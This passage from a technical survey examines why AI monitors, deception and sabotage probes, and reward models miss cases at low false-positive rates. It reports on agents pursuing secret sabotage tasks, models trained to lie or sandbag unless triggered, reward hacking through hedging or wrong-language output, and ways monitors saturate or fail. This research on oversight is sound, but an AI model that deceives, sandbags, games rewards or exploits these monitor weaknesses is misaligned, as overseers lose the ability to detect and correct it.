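There is little direct evidence on saturation in trusted monitors. Operators use these monitors on agents that might be working against the operators, but the attackers in the Oxford and Reflection tests were mainly users and outsiders.

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that pursued secret harmful tasks. The monitors read the agent's visible actions and gave each transcript a single score from 1 to 10, which avoids taking a maximum over message scores. The test had 7,500 transcripts, half of them harmful. A monitor chosen by trying out simple prompts did as well as one produced by much heavier prompt optimisation.

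Storf and colleagues compare monitors by partial AUROC over false positive rates from 0% to 20%. A monitor with a saturation floor of 5% could do well on that measure and still have no usable threshold at a 1% false positive rate. Their software also records a 5 when it can't read a valid score, so all those transcripts tie in the middle of the scale.

In *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents*, Chally and Jenish (2026) studied one agent in one environment and found that the wording of the scoring request determined which review budgets a trusted monitor could meet.

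Results from misuse monitors may still partly apply to monitors that watch for agents working against their operators. The saturation floor depends only on how many harmless transcripts the monitor gives the top score, so it is the same whoever the attacker is. Recall is less likely to be the same, because an agent working against its operator can choose harmful actions that resemble its ordinary work.

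## Tests of deception probes at low false-positive rates

A deception probe computes a continuous score, so two responses almost never tie exactly. Even so, some probes with high AUROCs miss most lies at an FPR of 1%. Published tests suggest two main causes. Some thresholds are set using the wrong unit or the wrong kind of text, and some honest responses score higher than lies.

### From token activations to a response score

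The basic probe is a logistic regression. If hₜ stands for one layer's activations at token t, the probe's logit there is

zₜ = w · hₜ + b.

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged.

The UK AI Security Institute probe described earlier is a rebuilt version of an older probe that Cooney and colleagues call the Apollo probe. They removed the last five words of each training statement, so the probe had to detect the effect of the instruction to be honest or to deceive without access to the statement's ending. A response's score is the mean over its visible tokens, excluding any written reasoning, and the threshold is the score that 1% of Alpaca answers reached.

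A mean over dozens of tokens can take a practically unlimited number of values, so an operator can set almost any FPR that the sample is large enough to measure. Scores can still cluster closely, and rounding can then make them equal.

### Pooled tokens and whole responses

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the Apollo probe's published recall only by copying an apparent error in its released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of token scores, pooled across all the harmless responses. But the threshold applies to whole responses, so it should have been the 99th percentile of response scores. With the corrected threshold, recall on a roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

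An invented example shows how the two percentiles can differ. Suppose 980 of 1,000 harmless responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring below 1. The other 20 have ten tokens each, and their mean scores are spread evenly between 3 and 5. These short responses make up 2% of responses but only 0.2% of tokens (200 of 98,200), so the 99th percentile of token scores is below 1. A threshold there flags all 20 short responses, for an FPR of at least 2%. An FPR of 1% requires a threshold of about 4. If 96 of 100 lies have means above 1 and 73 have means above 4, raising the threshold to 4 lowers recall from 96% to 73%.

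Pooling token scores can also make a threshold too strict. If every harmless response has 98 tokens that score 0 and two that score 5, the 99th percentile of token scores is 5, but each response has a mean score of 0.1. In the replication, the correction lowered recall, so the pooled threshold must have been too low, and the published 96% recall came with an FPR above 1% on the harmless responses.

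The correction didn't change the probe's scores or their order, so it isn't evidence against the probe's ranking. It shows that about 23% of the lies scored between the two thresholds. Cooney and colleagues add that the probe's developers had found threshold selection unstable, with small choices, such as which layer to read, causing large changes in recall. Crowded scores could cause that instability, but so could differences in ranking between layers.

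### Prompted lies and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues also compared two kinds of lying. In the prompted tests, a system prompt led a model to lie about trivia questions it could answer correctly. For the trained tests, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide something about themselves. For example, some models assumed the user was a woman and used feminine verb forms when translating the user's words into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

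The team tested two other detectors alongside the Apollo probe. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to the question of whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions classifier looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. Each detector's threshold flagged 1% of Alpaca answers.

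The table gives AUROC and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector does not flag. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
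| Unrelated-questions classifier | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The fall in AUROC means that ranking got worse. Balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold, so comparing the two measures gives a rough estimate of how much worse ranking and a badly placed threshold each contributed to the loss. Let J be the largest amount by which recall exceeds the FPR at any threshold. AUROC can then be at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. An AUROC of 0.75 therefore requires a J of at least 0.29, which means that some threshold has a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was 0.52, so a better threshold would have recovered at least 0.13 of the 0.33 it lost. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, the best balanced accuracy is 0.68, and the threshold accounts for about half of the loss.

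This split applies to an operator who cares equally about missed lies and false alarms. Under the same assumption about the scores, an AUROC of 0.75 gives a recall of 8.5% and a balanced accuracy of 0.54 at a 1% FPR, so even a threshold set at exactly that rate would hardly have improved on 0.52. For an operator who needs a 1% FPR, poor ranking is probably most of the problem.

The Did-You-Lie and Apollo probes had the same AUROC on trained lies, but recall exceeded FPR by 30 percentage points for the Did-You-Lie probe and by 4 for the Apollo probe. Either the Did-You-Lie probe's threshold suited the new data better or it ranked the highest-scoring cases better. A new threshold would help the unrelated-questions classifier much less, because its AUROC of 0.62 implies a best balanced accuracy of about 0.59 if the scores are normally distributed.

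There is good reason to doubt the Alpaca threshold, because the honest answers in the trained tests were about the model itself, such as whether it knew the user's age, while Alpaca consists of everyday tasks. If a probe gives unusually low scores to everything a model says about itself, lies and honest answers both fall below the threshold. If it gives unusually high scores, the threshold flags both. Either shift would bring balanced accuracy close to 0.5 without changing AUROC.

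The Apollo probe also failed without fine-tuning, so training was not the only cause of its failure. When the team used only a system prompt to make a model hide what it knew about the user's gender, the probe's AUROC was 0.68 and its balanced accuracy was 0.50. The Did-You-Lie probe did well on these prompted lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning is a more plausible explanation for its decline than for the Apollo probe's failure.

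Better probes can rank many of the trained lies well. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested larger probes, trained on about 163,000 transcripts, on seven of the same fine-tuned models. AUROC was at least 0.90 on four of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide an assumption about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately does badly at maths. The team suspects the last model often doesn't believe it has the hidden goal, in which case its denials aren't lies. AUROC on that model rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

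### Deceptive reports by agents

The probe for falsified statements in *AgentDecept* had an AUROC of 0.979 but caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% FPR. It caught 56.8% at a 2% FPR and all of them at 5%. If the scores for deceptive and non-deceptive runs were normally distributed with equal spread, the same AUROC would give a recall of 71% at a 1% FPR.

There were only 37 deceptive runs, so these figures correspond to 7, 21 and 37 detected runs. A 95% confidence interval for recall at the strictest threshold is about 10% to 34%, which is wide but well below 71%.

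The comparison also mixes units. Recall is the share of deceptive runs with at least one token above the threshold, while the FPR is the share of neutral turns that the probe flags. The agents averaged 16 turns per run. If each turn had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the probe would flag about 15% of harmless runs of that length.

That rate can't be right if the AUROC compares whole runs. At the strictest threshold, 81.1% of deceptive runs scored below the threshold, so every harmless run above it outscored at least 81.1% of the deceptive ones. An AUROC of 0.979 means that harmless runs outscored deceptive runs in at most 2.1% of pairs, so at most 0.021/0.811, or 2.6%, of harmless runs could have been above the threshold. One explanation is that the false alarms were concentrated in a few runs. Another is that some of the neutral turns came from deceptive runs, where a high score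 before or after the lie would raise the threshold even though an operator might want that flag.

These results don't suggest a large tie at the top score. If more than 1% of neutral turns had shared that score, no threshold would have met the 1% target. Recall also rose in steps as the threshold fell, so the deceptive runs had a range of scores. Most of them scored lower than the highest-scoring neutral turns. The team computed the activations by replaying Gemini's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, so a probe that reads the agent's own activations might rank the runs differently.

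### Sabotage probes and text monitors on the same steps

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared probes with language-model monitors on agents that had secret side tasks. One set of tests used 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of sabotage by AI agents. After each tool call, they appended a question asking whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They ran the probe once with "Yes" filled in as the answer and once with "No", and used the difference between the two scores.

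Steps counted as harmless if they came from honest runs or from before the side task began. All later steps counted as harmful. The team set each threshold on the harmless test steps, so a shift between calibration and test data cannot explain any low recall.

The MLP ensemble probe averages the outputs of small neural networks applied to single-token activations at six layers. The EFC probe uses the mean and covariance of activations across many tokens, and the axial probe is a small transformer that processes activations across tokens and layers. The table gives recall at 1% FPR on three agents for these probes and for two monitors that output a score from 0 to 100.

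| Detector | Qwen3.5-397B | Nemotron-3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP ensemble | 21.8% | 39.2% | 30.5% |
| Axial probe | 50.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| EFC probe | 73.0% | 29.1% | 64.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | No threshold | No threshold | 65.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

On the Qwen agent, the probes' AUROCs were within 0.05 of one another, but the EFC probe detected more than three times as many harmful steps as the MLP ensemble. Both had a measured FPR of 1.0%, so tied scores did not make either threshold stricter. The MLP ensemble must have ranked more harmless steps above harmful ones among its highest scores.

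Applying a sigmoid at each layer before averaging doesn't consistently make ranking worse, although it could lose some useful differences between large logits. The MLP ensemble does this and still beat the EFC and axial probes on the Nemotron agent. An ensemble of linear probes that uses the same sigmoid did better still, with a recall of 45.6%.

The text monitors have a saturation problem. When a monitor refused to answer or its provider blocked the request, the team gave the step the highest suspicion score. On the Qwen agent, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about half of the harmful steps and 4.8% of the harmless ones. The harmless refusals alone ruled out any threshold at a 1% or 2% FPR. The refusals were still informative, since treating them as unflagged steps would have lowered AUROC to chance or below. An operator could rank refusals just below explicit scores of 100. A threshold could then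 flag only the explicit 100s, if few enough harmless steps receive that score.

Other ties came from the scores themselves. On BashArena, a benchmark of system-administration tasks, the Nemotron agent also monitored its own runs. It gave a score of 100 to 1.03% of 43,846 harmless steps, about 13 more steps than a 1% false-positive limit allows. Even a threshold of 100 therefore exceeded the limit, although flagging a random 97% of the tied steps would have met it. On the same runs, the EFC probe caught about 66% of harmful steps.

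A text monitor with a usable threshold can also have low recall at a low false-positive rate despite a high AUROC. On the Qwen agent's BashArena runs, Haiku had an AUROC of 0.976 and the EFC probe 0.980, but recall at 1% FPR was 35% for Haiku and 73% for the probe. The published figures don't show how much of this gap came from Haiku's coarse scores and how much from worse ranking near the top.

### Raised scores on a harmless model

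The choice of harmless text also matters when auditors compare whole models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models and another had to find those that deliberately underperformed on tests. Two of the five did so unless the input contained a secret trigger.

The auditors compared each model's probe scores on the tests with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations that the model had not written. Maple, a harmless model that occasionally switched languages while reasoning, scored higher on the tests than on these conversations, which made the auditors more suspicious of it. After the exercise, the researchers repeated the comparison using Alpaca, a larger and more varied dataset, and the difference disappeared because it had come from the original baseline.

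A better baseline would not have prevented every false alarm. The training team had taught two of the models to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. Both habits set off the probes, even though one of these models was harmless. The auditors could see which text had triggered the probes but had no clean way to correct for it.

The probes did give consistently raised scores to Cedar, a model that underperformed on many tests. The auditors didn't trust this result enough to act on it, and at first gave only a 25% probability that Cedar was underperforming deliberately. They relied mainly on other methods for their verdicts, including the 91% probability they initially gave for Maple. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how hard probe scores are to interpret than of recall at a fixed FPR.

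### Evidence of saturation in probe scores

Saturation is not needed to explain any of these probe failures, and one comparison is evidence against it. Hollinsworth and colleagues report each probe's log loss on held-out examples from their training dataset, using activations from the Qwen agent's model. The loss was 0.241 for the MLP ensemble's networks and 0.066 for the EFC probe, which correspond to typical probabilities of 0.79 and 0.94 for the correct label. The EFC probe's probabilities were therefore probably closer to 0 and 1, yet it had much higher recall at 1% FPR on the sabotage tests. Those tests used different data, so the comparison is only suggestive.

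Hollinsworth and colleagues plot the scores of honest and false denials for each fine-tuned model, with a threshold at a 2% false-positive rate (FPR), and Taylor and colleagues plot scores by task. The main text of *AgentDecept* has no score histogram, though one would have helped explain the steep fall in recall between 2% and 1% FPR. Cooney and colleagues have released their detectors, and Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their probes, so other researchers can compute the raw scores and count any ties.

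## Measurements of reward-model scores

Reward models are either scalar or generative, and ties are mainly a problem for generative ones. Generative reward models write a grade, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and many of them give the top grade to most responses. Scalar reward models output an unbounded number, so two responses rarely get exactly the same score, and pairwise training keeps widening the gaps between scores. However, scalar scores are hard to compare between prompts.

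### Scalar rewards and written grades

*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how far apart the scalar scores of two correct answers can be. The prompt was a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has many correct answers because the tournament includes several events. The scalar reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 18 means that people would prefer the first answer with a probability that rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. A wrong answer, Jack Sock, scored −18.8, slightly above Farah. None of these scores tie, but the size of a gap is a poor measure of the difference in quality.

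Written grades instead bunch at the top of the scale. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had three open language models rate the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 5. The most likely grade was 5 for 55% of responses with Qwen3-8B, 69% with Llama-3.1-70B and 77% with Llama-3.1-8B. For two Claude models, they averaged ten sampled grades per response. The mean can take 41 values, but 27% of pairs of responses to the same prompt still tied for one model and 36% for the other.

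Models that grade videos can also cluster their scores too tightly. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' grades from 1 to 5 with human ratings of 240 videos. The grades that Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote had a standard deviation of 0.20. Giving the model explicit criteria raised this to 0.28, but two-thirds of the pairs still tied when models wrote their grades out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's grades were too spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.50. Criteria reduced this to 1.16, closer to the spread of the human ratings.

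### Top grades for translations

In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often two language models gave translations the highest possible grade. They used seven datasets: a Chinese-English set they built, one of news translations, four from a 2022 evaluation that also covered German and Russian, and a difficult set of idioms, slang and technical terms. Each model graded translations either one at a time or alongside other translations of the same sentence. The table gives the lowest and highest share of top grades across the datasets.

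| Judge | Graded one at a time | Graded side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.2% to 64.0% | 22.0% to 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.6% to 47.4% | 3.4% to 13.1% |

Some translations deserve the top grade, so these shares don't by themselves show that the judges were wrong. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly, is better evidence. A tie counts as correct only if the two translations are equal. Side-by-side grading raised average ranking accuracy outside the team's own dataset from 56.2% to 70.1% for Gemini and from 51.7% to 67.7% for DeepSeek.

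The gain was largest on the difficult set, where DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 81.8%. Each pair there has an expert translation and a machine translation, and the team assumed that the expert's was better, so every tie counted as an error. When DeepSeek scored the two translations differently, it may have ranked them quite well, even though its initial accuracy was close to that of guessing. Breaking its ties at random would have ranked about half of the tied pairs correctly.

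A reward model that scores translations one at a time can rank them almost as accurately as one that compares them. The team trained three reward models from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. A scalar model that scored each translation separately had an average accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 64.4% for GRRM, which compares translations before grading them. The third model, which wrote a grade for each translation separately, averaged 48.6%. It was also trained on different labels, Gemini's one-at-a-time grades, so the written format may not explain the whole gap.

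### Tied scores in group-based training

Ties matter a great deal in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method of reinforcement learning for language models. The model being trained writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. GRPO then standardises each reward rᵢ within the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes responses with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If all eight responses in a group get a 10, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. If seven get a 10 and one gets a 9, the mean is 9.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so Aᵢ is +0.38 for each 10 and −2.65 for the 9. If the 9 was a grading error, training pushes hardest against a response that is as good as the others.

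The size of the gap between the one lower score and the rest does not affect the normalized scores. Seven 10s and a 9 become +0.38 and −2.65, as do seven 10s and a 2, or seven 10s and a 9.99. Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. The 9 would then get −0.875 and the 2 would get −7, so a small error would have less effect than a large one.

Even when a high share of translations get the top grade, most groups can still contain different grades. If each translation had an independent 64% chance of getting the top grade, 17% of groups of four and 3% of groups of eight would consist entirely of top grades. The real figures are probably higher, because all translations of an easy sentence are likely to do well.

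Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured how often all the answers in a group received the same reward. They trained one language model both to answer prompts and to write the criteria by which a judge scored the answers. On 100 fixed prompts, between 27% and 32% of groups were tied in this way at the checkpoints from step 200 to step 800, and 44% were tied at step 1,000. With only 100 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so only the last rise is notable. The model's average benchmark score rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

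Identical rewards can result from weak criteria or from nearly identical responses. To tell these apart, Chen and colleagues measure how often three-word sequences recur across a group of responses and how similar the responses are in meaning. Their system skips a group whose responses are alike in both respects. If the responses vary but the rewards don't, the system treats the criteria as weak and uses the group to train better ones. It doesn't account for responses that differ but are equally good, which should receive equal rewards.

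If a reward model gives every response in a group the same score, rescaling the scores can't separate the responses. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) compared several remedies for groups in which every response gets the same high reward. Adding plausible wrong answers to the group worked best, while changing the reward statistics was less reliable. When training combines a judge's score with another reward, it can continue after the judge's scores tie, but the judge no longer contributes to it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) studies this in models that write plans and are rewarded partly for whether the plan works when executed. It proves that if a judge gives every plan in a group the same score, the expected reward ranks the plans only by their chance of working.

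Yang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a translation model. With the reward model that graded each translation separately, rewards climbed quickly and levelled off near the maximum. With GRRM, they rose more slowly and kept varying. A general-purpose language model then rated translations from English into seven other languages. The translation model's average rating was 65.7 before this training and 83.9 after training with GRRM. After training with the other reward model, it fell to 8.2 because the translation model had started answering in English.

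Ties alone can't explain that collapse, because training on the scalar reward model also led to answers in English, though the average rating fell only to 64.9. Both reward models must have given high scores to text in the wrong language, which is a ranking error. An early plateau near the maximum reward could therefore mean that the translations have become as good as the grader can recognise, or that the translation model has learned to produce bad text that the grader scores highly.

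A fall in a reward model's AUROC during training is just as ambiguous. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, studied scorers that check only one requirement of a good answer. In one experiment, a scorer checked the format of maths answers, which also had to be correct. After training, its AUROC for telling fully successful answers from failures fell from 0.919 to 0.506, but its AUROC for telling successes from badly formatted answers was still 0.995. Training had almost eliminated formatting errors, so 96% of the remaining failures were well-formatted wrong answers. A perfect format checker gives these the same score as correct answers, so its AUROC is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of failures that are well formatted. At q = 0.96, the AUROC is 0.52, even though the checker makes no formatting errors.

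### One threshold for many prompts

Pairwise training does not give scores a common zero across prompts, so a single threshold can fail even when no scores tie. Suppose two prompts each have one response that people rate 3 and one that they rate 1. A reward model gives scores of 3 and 1 on the first prompt and 9 and 7 on the second. It ranks both pairs correctly and its gaps match the human ratings, but a filter that blocks scores below 5 blocks both responses to the first prompt and neither response to the second.

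Training on ratings instead of pairs can correct this. If eⱼ is the difference between the reward and the rating of response j, the mean squared error for a prompt splits into two parts:

mean of eⱼ² = mean of (eⱼ − ē)² + ē²,

where ē is the mean of the differences. In the example, both errors on the second prompt are 6, so the first part is 0 and the second is 36. Pairwise training penalises nothing that resembles the second part.

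Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the effect of that second part by training otherwise identical reward models with and without it. For the larger of two model sizes, leaving it out raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 75.3% to 76.1%. But when each model selected the best 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses selected by the model trained without it had an average human rating 0.118 points lower on a scale of 0 to 4. A benchmark that compares only responses to the same prompt would have given the higher score to the model that was worse at this selection.

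*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025; first version December 2024) reports an early measurement of how reward-model scores differ between prompts. The researchers used a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts, then plotted each score against its rank among the responses to the same prompt. A perfectly calibrated model, in the paper's sense, would put every point on the same straight line. On most prompts the points were far from that line, and the distance varied between prompts. The measurement covered only one reward model and ten prompts, so it established little about how common or large the problem is.

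The *Poolwise* experiments cover many more prompts and models. On HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, differences between prompts accounted for virtually none of the variation in human ratings, but for 34% to 64% of the variation in six scalar reward models' scores. The share was 45% to 64% for the three models trained on pairs and only somewhat lower, at 34% to 57%, for the three trained on ratings, so training on ratings does not guarantee a common scale across prompts.

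Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also set a threshold for each model that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer, an older dataset. The same thresholds kept between 26% and 35% of responses in the other half, but between 46% and 60% on HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. Some of this increase could reflect better responses, since the two datasets draw on different sources. When the team instead set thresholds to limit the share of unhelpful responses among those kept, that share changed by at most five percentage points for four of the six models. An operator with a fixed review budget would still have a problem, because the number of cases on either side of the threshold could double.

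Correcting scores by subtracting each prompt's average can remove useful information. The team generated twelve extra responses to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts and subtracted their mean score from the scores of the original responses. This kept the order within each prompt the same, but the average helpfulness of the top-scoring 30% fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six models. Before the subtraction, it had been between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. On some prompts, most of the responses really were better than average, and the subtraction left fewer of them in the top 30%.

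In *InfAlign*, Balashankar and colleagues replace each response's reward with the share of 100 sampled responses to the same prompt that score lower. This puts the scores for every prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, which suits training, where only comparisons within a prompt matter. In a safety filter, it would hide prompts on which nearly every response is harmful, because the least harmful response would still score close to 1. GRRM's side-by-side grades have the same drawback, since the best of four bad translations can get a high grade.

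### The argument for coarser rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues argue that reward models used for training often produce too few tied scores. When two responses are equally good, any difference between their scores reflects something other than quality, such as style, and the model being trained can learn to exploit it.

The paper defines two measures, both of which treat a reward gap smaller than a tolerance ε as a tie. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than ε. Specificity, which has a different meaning in statistics, is the probability that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. On the Wimbledon prompt, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83% but a specificity of only 25%.

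A simple model shows why changing the tolerance ε isn't enough. Suppose quality comes in whole steps, and the reward equals quality plus random noise of up to half a step in either direction. The noise never reverses the order of two responses of different quality. For responses one step apart, discriminative ability is 1 − ε²/2, and specificity is ε(2 − ε). Their average is highest at ε = 2/3, where it is 5/6. If there are only two levels of quality, a threshold halfway between them makes both measures 1. An operator can't count on the two conditions this proof requires, which are that the noise never crosses the midpoint and that the midpoint is known for each prompt.

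The team estimates how uncertain each score is by running the reward model four times with a random 2% of its internal values switched off. For each prompt, it then groups responses whose scores probably differ by less than a set amount, and replaces each score with its group's rank. The method slowed training by about 15%. The table shows the results on the part of RewardBench 2 in which prompts can have several correct answers. The last column is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscored every incorrect one.

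| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | All correct answers on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 99.0% → 74.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 88.2% → 67.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 83.3% → 35.3% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 68.6% → 36.3% |

Coarser scores raised specificity for every model and also raised the average of the first two measures. But they put more correct and incorrect answers in the same group, so the values in the last column fell sharply.

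The training results are the strongest evidence. In one experiment, the team built a reward model from preference data in which 80% of pairs rewarded following instructions and 20% rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A model trained on the raw scores filled its answers with hedges and followed instructions less well as training went on. With the coarser scores, the model hedged less and kept following instructions.

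The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the four reward models in the table and tested it on instruction following and two sets of maths problems. Coarser scores improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the team found no significant decline in the other 14. In some of those 10, the model still got worse with training, but by less. On the harder maths set, it scored 47.2% before training, 39.5% after training on GRM's raw scores and 45.9% after training on the coarser ones. The other 14 included a large drop that did not count as significant because the runs varied so widely. With Skywork V2 and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the average on the harder maths set fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because one of three runs failed.

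The argument for coarser rewards is compatible with the need for graded scores in a review queue, because a meaningless difference between scores does more harm in training than in review. In GRPO, standardisation can turn a meaningless difference of 0.01 into a strong learning signal. In a review queue, the same difference between two equally harmful cases only changes which one the reviewer sees first. Ties between harmful and harmless cases waste the review budget, and coarser scores create more of them. The ranks from this method also apply only within one prompt, so they can't order cases from different prompts. A developer who uses one reward model for both purposes can train on the coarse ranks and keep the original scores for review.

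## Experiments that switch written reasoning on and off

The tools compared so far differ in training, size and prompt as well as in how they produce scores. To isolate the effect of written reasoning, Chegini and colleagues ran 11 models on the same cases with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning usually raised accuracy, but it lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate for every model on every task they tried.

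### One model in two modes

The team studied safety classification and hallucination detection. The safety classification cases came from four sets of prompts and five sets of responses. In hallucination detection, a model reads a question, a retrieved text and an answer, and decides whether the text supports the answer. The model should flag unsupported answers instead of harmful content, so the FPR is the share of supported answers that it flags. The hallucination cases came from six datasets, including CovidQA and PubMedQA on medicine and FinanceBench on company accounts.

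Five of the eleven models were general-purpose Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Three were reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The other three were fine-tuned: a Llama 3 safety classifier that the team trained and two Lynx hallucination detectors. All eleven date from 2025 or earlier.

For the general-purpose models, one prompt asked for reasoning and then a label, and the other asked only for a label. Reasoning models write out their reasoning by default, so the team started each model's output with an empty reasoning section, which made it go straight to the label. In both modes, the team computed the score from the logits of the two labels, as described earlier. In a check on Qwen2.5-32B, the two labels together had more than 99% of the probability on average, so ignoring all other words made little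 difference.

The comparison is less clean for the fine-tuned safety classifier. Every example in its training data included reasoning, so it was never trained to give a direct verdict. This should have put the mode without reasoning at a disadvantage.

### Accuracy and recall at 1% FPR

With reasoning, the fine-tuned safety classifier's average accuracy rose from 76.9% to 80.6%, but its recall at a 1% FPR fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. At a 5% FPR, recall fell from 62.6% to 46.0%. At a 0.1% FPR, which is closer to the rates that operators of large systems need, recall fell from 19.8% to 3.7%.

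The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures. It gives the recall that the classifier with reasoning would have at 1% FPR if the cases it flagged at the default threshold of 0.5 were ranked in random order.

| Dataset | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | FPR at 0.5, with | Recall at 1% FPR, without | Recall at 1% FPR, with | Same, if flagged cases were in random order |
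|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompts* | | | | | |
| ToxicChat | 86.7% → 92.6% | 6.7% | 63.0% | 27.3% | 13.2% |
| WildGuard | 89.2% → 90.4% | 7.9% | 60.2% | 23.7% | 11.2% |
| Aegis | 87.2% → 87.5% | 11.0% | 53.4% | 22.4% | 7.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 66.6% → 81.4% | 24.8% | 42.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% |
| *Responses* | | | | | |
| BeaverTails | 75.0% → 77.3% | 14.3% | 30.7% | 8.4% | 5.0% |
| WildGuard | 65.4% → 75.1% | 9.3% | 21.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
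| SafeRLHF | 66.0% → 64.5% | 23.8% | 13.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| HarmBench | 83.4% → 70.9% | 44.1% | 21.2% | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| XSTest | 95.7% → 84.8% | 17.9% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 5.4% |

Reasoning reduced recall to zero on HarmBench and XSTest and also lowered accuracy by 11 to 12 percentage points. The trade-off between accuracy and recall therefore holds on average but not on these two datasets.

Some of the accuracy gains with reasoning came from the default threshold rather than better judgement. Judging by the published rates, about 13% of the ToxicChat prompts were harmful. Without reasoning, the classifier has a recall of 85.9% at a threshold set for a 5% false positive rate. That means an accuracy of about 94%, compared with 92.6% with reasoning at the default threshold. On OpenAI Moderation, the same calculation gives about 89% without reasoning, compared with 81.4% with it. An operator who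 can move the threshold may not need reasoning for the extra accuracy.

Other models showed the same pattern, though the size of the effect varied a lot. Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of 19 combinations of model and task, and lowered average recall at 1% FPR in all 19. Recall fell from 31.7% to 8.1% for QwQ-32B on safety. It fell only from 31.8% to 29.5% for Llama 3 8B without fine-tuning, and from 54.4% to 53.3% for K2-Think on hallucinations.

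Llama 3 8B was also one of the three exceptions on accuracy. Reasoning removed 705 of its 1,095 false alarms on the safety datasets and added 63, but it also made the model miss 998 of the 3,854 harmful cases it had caught without reasoning. Accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. In this model, reasoning mostly made the default verdict more lenient.

### Rising confidence on false positives

When the fine-tuned classifier reasoned, most of its scores lay within 0.1 of either end of the scale. To see how scores reach these extremes, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token, supplied the start of the answer and read the probability of "unsafe". For a harmless request for a script for a one-minute video about making money with AI tools, Llama 3 8B gave "unsafe" a probability of 9% at the start. This fell to almost zero while the reasoning restated the request, then rose and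 fell several times before reaching 99% once the text mentioned scams and get-rich-quick schemes.

The average probability of "unsafe" rose steadily during the reasoning and ended close to 1. But the team averaged only over false positives, which by definition end above 0.5, so the probability had to rise if it started low. An average over missed harmful cases would likewise have to end low. The more important part of the result is that the false positives ended near 0.99 instead of, say, 0.6, which the selection does not explain.

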